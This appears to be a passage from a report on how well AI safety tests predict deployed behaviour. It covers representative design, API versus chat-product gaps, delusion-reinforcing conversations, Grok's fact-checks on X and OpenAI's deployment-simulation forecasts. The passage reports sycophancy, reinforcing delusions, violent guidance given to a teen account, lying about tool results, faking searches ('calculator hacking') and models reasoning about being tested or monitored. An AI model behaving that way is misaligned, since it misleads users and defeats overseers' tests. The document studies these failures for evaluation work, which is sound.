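For an assistant on a platform, the features might include whether the thread is hostile, whether it has a photograph and whether the assistant has already replied in it. A large advantage of mapping failure rates across these features is that the results can remain useful when usage changes. If a craze for altering photographs changes what people ask, last month's random sample no longer has the right proportions. But the failure rate for a given combination of features may stay much the same, so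 the tester would only need new figures for how often that combination occurs.

Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024) drew on Brunswik to object to integrative design in *Representative design: A realistic alternative to (systematic) integrative design*. They argue that its map of conditions will include combinations that rarely or never occur, and that it gives researchers no way to tell which ones those are. Almaatouq and colleagues had praised a study of risky choices for covering the space of possible gambles much more densely than earlier work. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues point out that nobody had asked whether the gambles represented the ones the researchers wanted to generalise about.

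They want researchers to follow Brunswik's method and separate the effects of variables afterwards in the analysis. Like Brunswik, they don't reject systematic experiments. Researchers would first find out how people cope with their usual surroundings, then alter particular features of those surroundings and see what changes.

Sebastian Musslick and colleagues had a different worry, that integrative design could commit researchers to a set of experiments too early, when many are still working out which experiments and theories suit their field. The same could happen with tests for a social platform, because a list of features written before launch will leave out whatever users invent afterwards.

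Almaatouq and colleagues answered the commentaries in *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024). They concluded that the commentaries had increased their confidence in the method while raising important considerations about its use. This is too general to answer the Brunswikian objection. Their original article answers Musslick and colleagues better, since it lets researchers correct the first map by adding or dropping dimensions as results come in. But adding dimensions would not reveal how often each combination occurs.

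A tester can get that information by sampling the platform's traffic and use it to weight the results from the map. The invented figures below describe an assistant whose tester has mapped just two features.

| Situation | Misbehaviour rate | Share of traffic | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm thread, no photograph | 0.1% | 80% | 80 |
| Hostile thread, no photograph | 1% | 14% | 140 |
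| Calm thread with photograph | 1% | 5% | 50 |
| Hostile thread with photograph | 20% | 1% | 200 |

The four rates average about 5.5%, but the rate in live use would be 0.47%, less than a tenth as high. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues are right on this point, because a map that leaves out how often each situation occurs gives a badly wrong estimate of how often the assistant fails.

Yet a random sample would be a poor way to find the cause. Only about five of 500 requests would come from hostile threads with photographs, and the tester could expect just one of those to fail. Dividing the 500 tests equally among the four situations would produce about 25 failures in that group, enough to see that the combination is dangerous and start looking for the reason. Missing this problem would be serious, because that 1% of traffic accounts for 43% of all failures.

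The weighted estimate has its own weakness, because any artificial examples the tester uses to fill the map may differ from real threads in ways the map does not record. Using real threads wherever the log contains enough of them reduces this problem.

### What ecological validity means

People who want more realistic tests often ask for ecological validity, and psychologists have argued for decades over whether the phrase has any definite meaning. In a 1998 essay, Hammond said he thought the corruption of Brunswik's term had begun about 25 years earlier. He complained that authors were calling their own work ecologically valid merely because the conditions resembled ordinary life in some way. He also found it ironic that psychologists who had dismissed representative design were now demanding something close to it under the wrong name.

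Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, found that researchers had applied the term "real-world" to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, usually without defining it. Many seemed to assume that laboratories are artificial and simple while life is natural and complex. Holleman and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure naturalness or complexity in general. For example, a short formula can describe the small blurred patches of stripes that vision scientists use, so the patches are simple to the scientists, but a person looking at one in a scanner may find it much stranger than a photograph of zebras.

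The argument has been traced to a dispute in the 1890s over experiments on cats. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed how long they took to escape. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concretely unsuitable about them. Critics of safety tests can make the same mistake. Telling a benchmark's designer that it has no threads or leaves out the search tool is more helpful than calling it unrealistic.

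Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the particular context they care about. They would rather have separate accounts of how people look at each other while baking a cake, sharing a meal or sitting in a waiting room than one account of attention in the "real world". For a safety test of an AI assistant, this would mean replacing "real-world use" with a description such as "requests in English, made by tagging the assistant in public threads, in the month after release".

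The psychologist Mark Schmuckler thinks the term "ecological validity" is still useful. In 2001 he divided the concept into three dimensions: the content a subject receives, the task or response the experiment calls for, and the context in which the research takes place. Researchers have since applied this scheme to chatbots. In *Ecological Validity*, Schmuckler (2026) responds to the charge that the term is misused by arguing that ideas inevitably change over time and that a new meaning is not a fault in itself. He agrees, though, that researchers too often use the term to tick a box for their own work or to attack other people's.

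His dimensions are useful for describing safety tests. For example, a tester might take real threads from X and ask a model, through the API, whether each contains harassment. The content is realistic, but the task is not, because the assistant on X has to write replies, and a model that can recognise harassment may still write some. The context is also unrealistic, since the test leaves out the system prompt and the search tool. Averaging scores for the dimensions would hide which parts of the test are unrealistic, and Holleman and colleagues note that nobody has a formula for adding up such scores.

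Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both uses of the term. He sees them as connected because the validity of an experiment's cues determines the validity of the experiment. The cues do matter a great deal, as the invented example of the reader and the unsourced posts showed. But an experiment could copy every cue correctly and still require the wrong response, as the harassment test does.

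Holleman and colleagues report two other definitions of ecological validity that are precise enough to use. Clinicians who test people with brain injuries often take it to mean how well a test predicts trouble with everyday activities such as cooking or shopping. They can check this by comparing test scores with what patients do, and an AI developer could compare a predicted misbehaviour rate with the rate after release. The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined it by whether the subject experiences the situation as the researcher supposes. He noted that a strange laboratory tends to make young children anxious, so it suits a study of how they react to strange places but not of how they behave at home. A similar problem could arise when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, even a perfect copy of a thread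 may give the wrong result.

### Matching the design to the claim

Holleman, Dhami and colleagues advise researchers to choose their goal before their method, which reduces much of the disagreement. A claim about frequency, such as "the assistant misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 replies", requires a representative sample of situations, or results from a map weighted by such a sample. The success rate of a set of jailbreaks can't support this claim, however many the testers try, because they chose each one for its chance of success.

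An unrepresentative set of situations can be better for studying causes. Hoffrage and Hertwig give an example from a computer simulation of two rules that people might use to guess which of two German cities is larger. Under the first rule, people choose a city they recognise over one they don't, and guess if they recognise both. The second rule is the same except that, when people recognise both, they choose the name that comes to mind faster. Across all pairs from the 83 largest cities, the second rule was only about one percentage point more accurate. Among the ten largest, which most people recognise, it was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62% for the first rule. An experimenter who wanted to know which rule people follow would learn more from the 45 pairs among the ten largest cities than from a random sample of all 3,403 pairs, because the rules give different answers more often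 among the largest cities.

In live traffic, photographs and hostility may appear together too often for anyone to separate their effects. A tester who suspects the photographs affect the assistant's replies would do better to run hostile threads with and without them. To find the worst an assistant might do, the tester has to search for failures directly, starting with the situations where a single bad reply would cause the most harm.

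## Experiments that put the same prompts to the model and to the deployed product

A tester can check whether an API result applies to a product by sending the same prompt through the API and through the product and comparing the replies. In Brunswik's terms this is a systematic experiment, because the prompt stays fixed and only the route changes. Anyone who relies on a model-only test assumes at least that it gives the right result for the prompts it contains. The comparison can check that assumption, but it can't show how often users write such prompts.

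These experiments concern context validity, meaning whether a measurement made in one technical and social setting holds in another. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) builds on Schmuckler's dimension of context and measures the technical side of context on a large scale.

### Seven chat products and their APIs

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They matched each chat product with the API model that seemed closest to it, based on the provider's documents and the name in the chat window. Between March and May 2026, they sent both the same questions from nine benchmarks, five times each. Six of the benchmarks cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and a seventh covers expert knowledge. The other two measure social bias and sycophancy,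 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

The researchers spent most of their effort making the two routes comparable. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and personalisation, and used fresh browser profiles. They also disabled web search and other tools, except for Gemini's search, which could not be turned off. Instead, they added a request not to search to every Gemini prompt on both routes. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted all copies of a question within seconds, which left little time for a model update between copies. It stripped the formatting from the replies and scored both sets the same way. One of the researchers checked 1,280 of the scored answers by hand and disagreed with the software on 17.

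All seven systems did better through the API than through the chat products, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question received the same mark 96.9% of the time (test–retest agreement), compared with 94.8% through the chat products.

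The gap varied widely between benchmarks. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 had a statistically reliable gap. The API scored higher in 40 of these and the chat product in two, both involving GPT 5.3 Instant. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a blank in a sentence, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT.

The bias benchmark, BBQ, tells a short story about people from different social groups and then asks a question about them. One of the three possible answers is that there isn't enough information, and a model that relies on stereotypes will sometimes pick a person instead. On a sample of 200 questions, average accuracy was 93.3% through the API and 91.1% in the chat products, so the chat products gave about a third more wrong answers. GPT 5.3 Instant was more accurate in ChatGPT (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%),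 while GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 92.8% through the API to 90.8% in ChatGPT. A buyer comparing the two by their API scores would have picked GPT 5.4 Thinking, which was the less accurate of the two in ChatGPT.

The gap between the API and the chat products was much larger for sycophancy. The test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It pairs each of 100 posts in which readers had sided with the writer with a second version, told from the other side, in which the writer is at fault. A model that sides with the writer both times is agreeing with whoever asks. The models did this in 20.9% of the pairs through the API and in 32.8% through the chat products. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate doubled, from 27.4% to 55.8%. GPT 5.3 Instant was again the exception, with a lower rate in the chat product (29.4%) than through the API (32.4%),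 though that difference may be chance.

This test is closer than most benchmarks to what happens on X, where people ask Grok to settle arguments. An assistant that sided with whoever tagged it would do so in public, where the other person in the argument may be reading.

Wang and colleagues compare the gap to downgrading by a full model version. The sizes are similar. The gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0 points, and the absolute difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with its reasoning turned off averaged 4.5 points. But the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would not have been a downgrade on most of them.

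The controls are a more important limit. The researchers turned off search, memory and personalisation, so they compared the API with a reduced version of each product. That was reasonable, because a gap caused by web search would have been unsurprising. But people use these products with such features on, and an assistant like @grok depends on search. The 3.4-point gap therefore excludes the effects of these features, and the gap in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

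The paper also describes one control inconsistently, with a new chat for every question in the main text but a single session for all 200 bias questions in an appendix. A single session would probably have made little difference. When the researchers repeated the bias test with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku scored 83.1%, close to its 84.0% in the main run and still well below its 88.8% through the API.

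### Leaked system prompts, settings and hidden model versions

A chat product's hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause of differences between the product's answers and the model's. People have published what appear to be the system prompts of many chat products, and Wang and colleagues found such texts for five of their seven systems. They put each one before the same benchmark questions and sent the combined text through the API.

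With the leaked prompts, the API became less consistent. Test–retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, no longer reliably different from the chat products' 94.8%. The accuracy gap hardly moved. Its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. (Averaging the gaps listed in the paper's appendix gives smaller figures, about 3.8 and 4.2, which support the same conclusion.)

The sycophancy results suggest why. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model sided with the writer both times.

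| System | API alone | API with leaked system prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2 | 26.6 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2 | 44.1 | 33.2 |

Adding the system prompt to an API test can make the test a worse guide to the product. With GPT 5.4 Thinking, the prompt brought the API's sycophancy close to ChatGPT's. With Gemini, it raised sycophancy well above the product's level. With Claude Opus, it lowered sycophancy, although the product was more sycophantic than the API without the prompt. Someone who tested only GPT 5.4 Thinking might have wrongly concluded that the system prompt explained the whole difference between the API and the product.

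The leaked texts may be incomplete or out of date, as Wang and colleagues warn. Even a perfect copy would omit the filters and other software between the model and the user, as do the prompts that SpaceXAI publishes for @grok.

For four models on two benchmarks, the researchers also varied settings that an API user can control, including temperature, which governs how random the model's choice of words is, and the amount of reasoning the model does before answering. None of the eight sets of runs that varied randomness showed a reliable change in accuracy. Only one of the eight sets that varied reasoning did, with a range of 2.2 points. Settings are therefore an unlikely cause of the gaps on those two benchmarks, which averaged 2.4 points for these models. The researchers did not vary the settings on the sycophancy test, where the gap was five times as large, so settings might still explain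 part of that gap.

A more basic possibility is that the two routes lead to different models. Companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they generally do not reveal which one produced a given reply. A company might use a checkpoint in its chat product that costs less to run or has had extra training for conversation. It might also send some requests to a different model. Wang and colleagues treat this as the central limitation of their study. They found no reliable differences between accounts, but every account on a provider's chat product could be using the same undisclosed checkpoint.

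Nobody can conclude from these results that ChatGPT's system prompt or filters cause it to make more mistakes, because a different checkpoint could produce the same pattern. The finding that API scores are an unreliable guide to the product still holds, because users get the worse answers whatever the cause. But an engineer needs to know the cause to fix the problem. Someone inside the company can look for it by running a single checkpoint and adding the system prompt, tools and filters one at a time, but outsiders don't have the access to do this.

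### Twenty-turn conversations about delusions

A benchmark question gets one answer, but some harms develop over a long exchange. In 2025 news organisations reported that some people's delusions appeared to have deepened during long conversations with chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website.

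They started with 14 opening messages. Five were written as if by a user who seemed to be manic or losing touch with reality, such as a man who had slept two hours and thought the lifts were responding to his thoughts. Five concerned conspiracies, and the rest covered subjects such as AI consciousness. They ran each opening on both models by both routes, which gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

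Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. It was told to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to steer the conversation there itself. Research assistants pasted every message into the website by hand. Two of them graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (disagreeing, calming the user down, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total rating per turn.

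| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

OpenAI's documentation presented these API models as the ones used on the website, so each model's API and website scores should have matched. But ChatGPT-4o's harmful total was 72% higher through the API than on the website, and its score for suggesting outside help was 40 times as high on the website as through the API. An API test would have made the product look much worse than it was.

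For ChatGPT-5 the order reversed, with slightly more harmful behaviour and less protective behaviour on the website than through the API, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. The harmful totals differ by 0.31, which is less than the API figure's standard error of 0.65. The protective totals differ by more, but with 14 conversations in each condition that could also be chance. It is safer to conclude that the large gap in ChatGPT-4o did not carry over to ChatGPT-5.

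Testing through the API rather than the website also changes how much the newer model seems to have improved. Protective behaviour rose seventeenfold from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 through the API, but by about a third on the website. Harmful behaviour fell by 85% on one route and 69% on the other. ChatGPT-5 was a real improvement on both, but anyone who relied on the API would have greatly overestimated how much more often ChatGPT users now met resistance or a suggestion to seek help.

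Only the opening messages were identical. Kimi K2 based each later message on the reply it had just received, so an early difference could make two conversations diverge. This is a reasonable way to test a chatbot because real users also react to its replies. However, the totals reflect the path of each conversation as well as how each system handles a given message.

The ChatGPT-4o result is less reassuring than it looks in the table because the gap between the two versions narrowed during the conversation. The website version began with much less escalation and reinforcement of delusions than the API version, but after the fifteenth turn the two were about equally bad. In a test of single messages, the product would have looked safer than it was in long conversations.

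Kirgis and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark from which they had taken their openings. Spiral-Bench had tested ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025 through an API endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) with the same name as the one they used in early October. On the same 14 openings, graded by GPT-5 both times, harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviour was ahead by a similar margin in October.

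A change in the simulated user or the grading could have caused this, but ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a change in the model is much more likely. OpenAI had said that the endpoint pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 was in use in ChatGPT at the time.

Some endpoints carry a date and are meant to stay fixed, including two in Wang and colleagues' study. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that work on testing and aligning models is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. But testers have to choose between a fixed endpoint, which gives results that others can repeat but that may not match the product for long, and one that follows the product but can change in the middle of a study.

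The two human graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and their scores for harmful advice had a correlation of 0.09, which is close to no agreement. The main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used, so the large gap in ChatGPT-4o is probably not an artefact of the grading, but the small differences are less reliable. Because the openings came from a benchmark designed to provoke problematic responses, the scores do not measure how often ChatGPT reinforced delusions among its users.

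### Grok's answers on X

All of these chats were private. The best comparison that involves public posting is *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026). They collected every English-language request they could identify from February to September 2025 in which someone asked an AI account on X to check whether a post was true. They counted 1,671,841 such requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts. The figure has changed between versions of the paper. Indicator reported an estimate of almost 1.4 million, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite 1,555,275 from a version dated September 2026.

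Renault and colleagues compared the accounts' verdicts on a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, so an assistant as good as a professional should score about the same. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and their agreement rates did not differ reliably from the rate among the fact-checkers themselves.

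Someone who had tested Grok's fact-checking only through the API might therefore have judged it about as good as a professional's, while people on X were getting something worse. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Wack and Warren report that the September version expanded the sample to 188 posts, and that "Grok-3" agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. They don't specify whether "Grok-3" means the bot or the API. If it means the bot, the shortfall had shrunk to 1.4 points, and if it means the API, the new figure fits the earlier finding. Either way, agreement among the fact-checkers fell by almost five points between the two samples, so a nine-point difference among 100 posts is not strong evidence of the shortfall's size.

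Most disagreements between Grok and Perplexity were also milder than a flat contradiction. On posts that both accounts had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, one called a claim true and the other false 13.6% of the time, and they differed less sharply in the remaining third of cases. Wack and Warren found higher agreement when they set aside posts on which Grok had been undecided. When Perplexity's search model could reach a verdict, it agreed with Grok on 84.2% of the claims Grok had called true and 79.8% of those it had called false.

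Several things could make the bot perform worse than the API versions. The bot has a different system prompt and must fit its answer into a short public reply. The API versions may also have been different models. Timing may matter too. The bot typically answers within minutes, when a story may still be breaking, while a model that gets the same question weeks later can draw on newer reporting. In that case, the API test would overstate how well the model serves users on X even if the model were equally capable in both settings.

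In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, seeing an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Revealing that the fact-check came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond differently to it, while naming Perplexity had no such effect. Grok's replies on X always appear under the name @grok, so the same words can have a different effect there than in an unlabelled API transcript. A grader who scores only the text would miss this, because the misbehaviour rate stays the same even when the harm or benefit of each reply changes.

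Using accounts that represented teenagers aged 13 to 17, testers from Common Sense Media found that @grok reinforced stereotypes more often than the Grok app did and mimicked accents. They described its approach as "humor first, safety later". Its replies were shorter and less empathetic, and tended to end with a question that kept the user talking. When a tester using a 14-year-old's account asked about violence, @grok gave specific guidance.

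This evidence is useful because the testers used the finished product and examined offensive and dangerous replies, which the fact-checking study did not measure. But the published summary gives no failure rates for its comparison between the app and X. It supports the claim that @grok was looser than the app, but does not show by how much.

In both comparisons, Grok did better through the API or the app than on X. Neither comparison isolates the effect of being public, because moving to X also changes the system prompt, the length of the reply, the surrounding thread and possibly the model. The better-controlled experiments by Wang and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues left out threads, onlookers and third parties, so the social side of context validity remains almost unmeasured.

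### Correcting an API score

It would be convenient to deduct a few points from every API score and treat the result as a forecast for the product. The average gap that Wang and colleagues found, 3.4 points, is the natural candidate. Applied to two of their own results, it gives:

| Test | API score | Forecast after deducting 3.4 | Score in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, avoiding sycophancy | 72.6 | 69.2 | 44.2 |
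| GPT 5.3 Instant, bias questions | 91.5 | 88.1 | 93.9 |

The first forecast is 25 points too high and the second almost 6 points too low. In the second case, the unadjusted API score would have been more accurate. A fixed multiplier would do no better, since the sycophancy rate doubled for Claude Haiku and fell slightly for GPT 5.3 Instant. For ChatGPT-4o in long conversations, the correction would have had to improve the product's score instead of lowering it.

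API scores ranked systems more reliably when the systems differed widely. On the test of expert knowledge, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the seven systems ranked in nearly the same order through the API as in the chat products (rank correlation 0.96). On a general-knowledge benchmark where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. The average over the nine benchmarks was 0.52. Developers can probably rely on an API test to identify a very bad model, but not to choose between two good ones.

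The experiments are too small to give a correction for rare failures. Wang and colleagues used 200 bias questions and ran each five times, which did not add new situations. If a product fails in one reply out of 10,000 and its API in one out of 20,000, a study of that size would almost certainly find no failures in either. At 13,000 replies an hour, the product would produce about 16 more failures a day than the API's rate would predict.

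A developer can still measure the gap for its own product, using the kinds of failure it cares about, and adjust its API results to account for it. It would have to measure again after any change to the model or the system prompt. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint changed from mostly harmful to mostly protective behaviour in about two months under the same name, so a correction calculated in August would have been badly wrong by October.

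## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

A developer that can test a new model on conversations users have already had doesn't have to convert API scores into product scores. In deployment simulation, the developer keeps the opening of each conversation and replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made such forecasts for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and then compared them with live traffic.

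The method follows Brunswik's principle of sampling real situations. He sampled 174, and Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million conversations, including the live ones used to check the forecasts.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The team randomly samples user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message, so the part that remains may contain several turns. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble the real product.

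An automated audit searches these replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any important ones to its list. For each kind on the list, the team writes and then freezes instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

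Freezing the instructions stops the team from adjusting the grader until the forecast looks right, but it doesn't make the grader accurate. If the grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern the content of a reply, such as harassment, sexual content or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying.

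They measured the error of a forecast as a ratio:

**error = larger rate ÷ smaller rate**

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures forecast error as a ratio. In its example, a behaviour occurs in 10 replies out of 100,000, so forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. To avoid dividing by zero, the team added half a case to every count and one to every total. The ratio is convenient for rare failures, but it doesn't show how many there are, so an error of 2× could mean ten unexpected bad replies or ten thousand.

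### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results.

Across the three successors, the median error was 1.5×. Forecast and live rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Like the Berkeley student's 0.99, this is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures were hundreds of times as common as others.

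A developer about to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. OpenAI already had a way to estimate this, using a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this prompt set with deployment simulation on nine content categories over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the prompt set did so in seven.

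Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. The extremism prompts had produced no failures from any of the models, so they could only predict no change. Without extremism, simulation would score nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven, a much smaller advantage for simulation. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither was much better than chance.

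A developer can also assume that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. This requires no new testing, and the resulting forecast turned out to be hard to improve on. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
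| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The first row shows the method's best result. The simulation correctly predicted that the new model would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as the old one. The worst result was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the simulation predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

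Across all 20 categories, simulation had no advantage over assuming no change (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two-thirds of the time. The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live results, which gives common failures the most weight. Simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average score more than any other forecast did, and without that category the average would have favoured simulation.

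Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× in every category in the first group. The developer also doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. Still, simulation gave warning of the lies about tools, which a forecast of no change could never do.

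The timing weakens the evidence further. The team publicly filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved its software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected mistakes in the figures for both rival methods. The final comparison with the difficult prompts favours simulation (p = 0.047), but the team says not to treat it as confirmatory. The forecasts filed before the release, the only ones that could have informed the decision to release, did not reliably beat either rival method.

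The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the team later simulated that release, the audit would have caught it. The team found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live traffic, and calculated that it could rule out any new behaviour occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations sampled, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten occurrences. The calculation assumes that the audit notices anything that occurs ten times, and one known success is weak evidence for that.

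### Errors from the replay and errors from the openings

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed since the team sampled them. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying the model again, this time on openings from its own live conversations. If the new replay still differs from live traffic, the replay environment must be at fault, because the model and the openings are both right. The difference between the old replay and the new one shows the effect of outdated openings. Written as ratios:

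**forecast ÷ live rate = (replay on old openings ÷ replay on new openings) × (replay on new openings ÷ live rate)**

For example, a replay on old openings might give 12 failures per 100,000 replies, a replay on new openings 10, and live traffic 40 (all invented numbers). Using old openings multiplies the forecast by 1.2 (12/10) and the replay environment multiplies it by 0.25 (10/40), so the forecast is 0.3 times the live rate, or about 3.3 times too low. The environment alone would have made it four times too low, but the old openings offset part of that error.

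For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused the largest forecasting errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replays with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. It has since corrected this. Sending a real user's prompt to the model by a different route can change the result, and Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared APIs with chat products.

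OpenAI calls this good news because its engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That is reasonable for ChatGPT over those months, but the openings may have mattered little only because people used it in much the same way before and after the release. The paper warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

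Replaying openings from the last few weeks before release might reduce the error further. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation.

A developer can also check its environment before release by replaying the model that is already live. In the replays, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, while its live rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the live rate of 63.4. But the same correction worsens the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent crime, and across the nine content categories it helps about as often as it hurts. Replaying the live model can therefore reveal that the environment is poor, but it doesn't reliably correct the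 forecasts.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Williams and colleagues also checked for evaluation awareness. They compared GPT-5.2's real conversations and replays with traditional tests, including a mathematics exam, coding benchmarks and tests for deception. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test.

The copies classified 99–100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. The obvious clues were in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copies mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

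A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought. The model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the tests of deception and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It considered how it would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 62% to 76% of those samples and in 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

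Replays can still contain clues that the model is being tested. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply mentions tools that return errors and files that have changed since the model last read them. These also occur in real use, and the reply suggests they may explain why models show slightly less evaluation awareness in replays without simulated tools than in live traffic.

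### Simulating the tools

An opening contains only text, but many replies depend on tools. A coding agent may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. The developer usually can't restore all the systems involved to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast.

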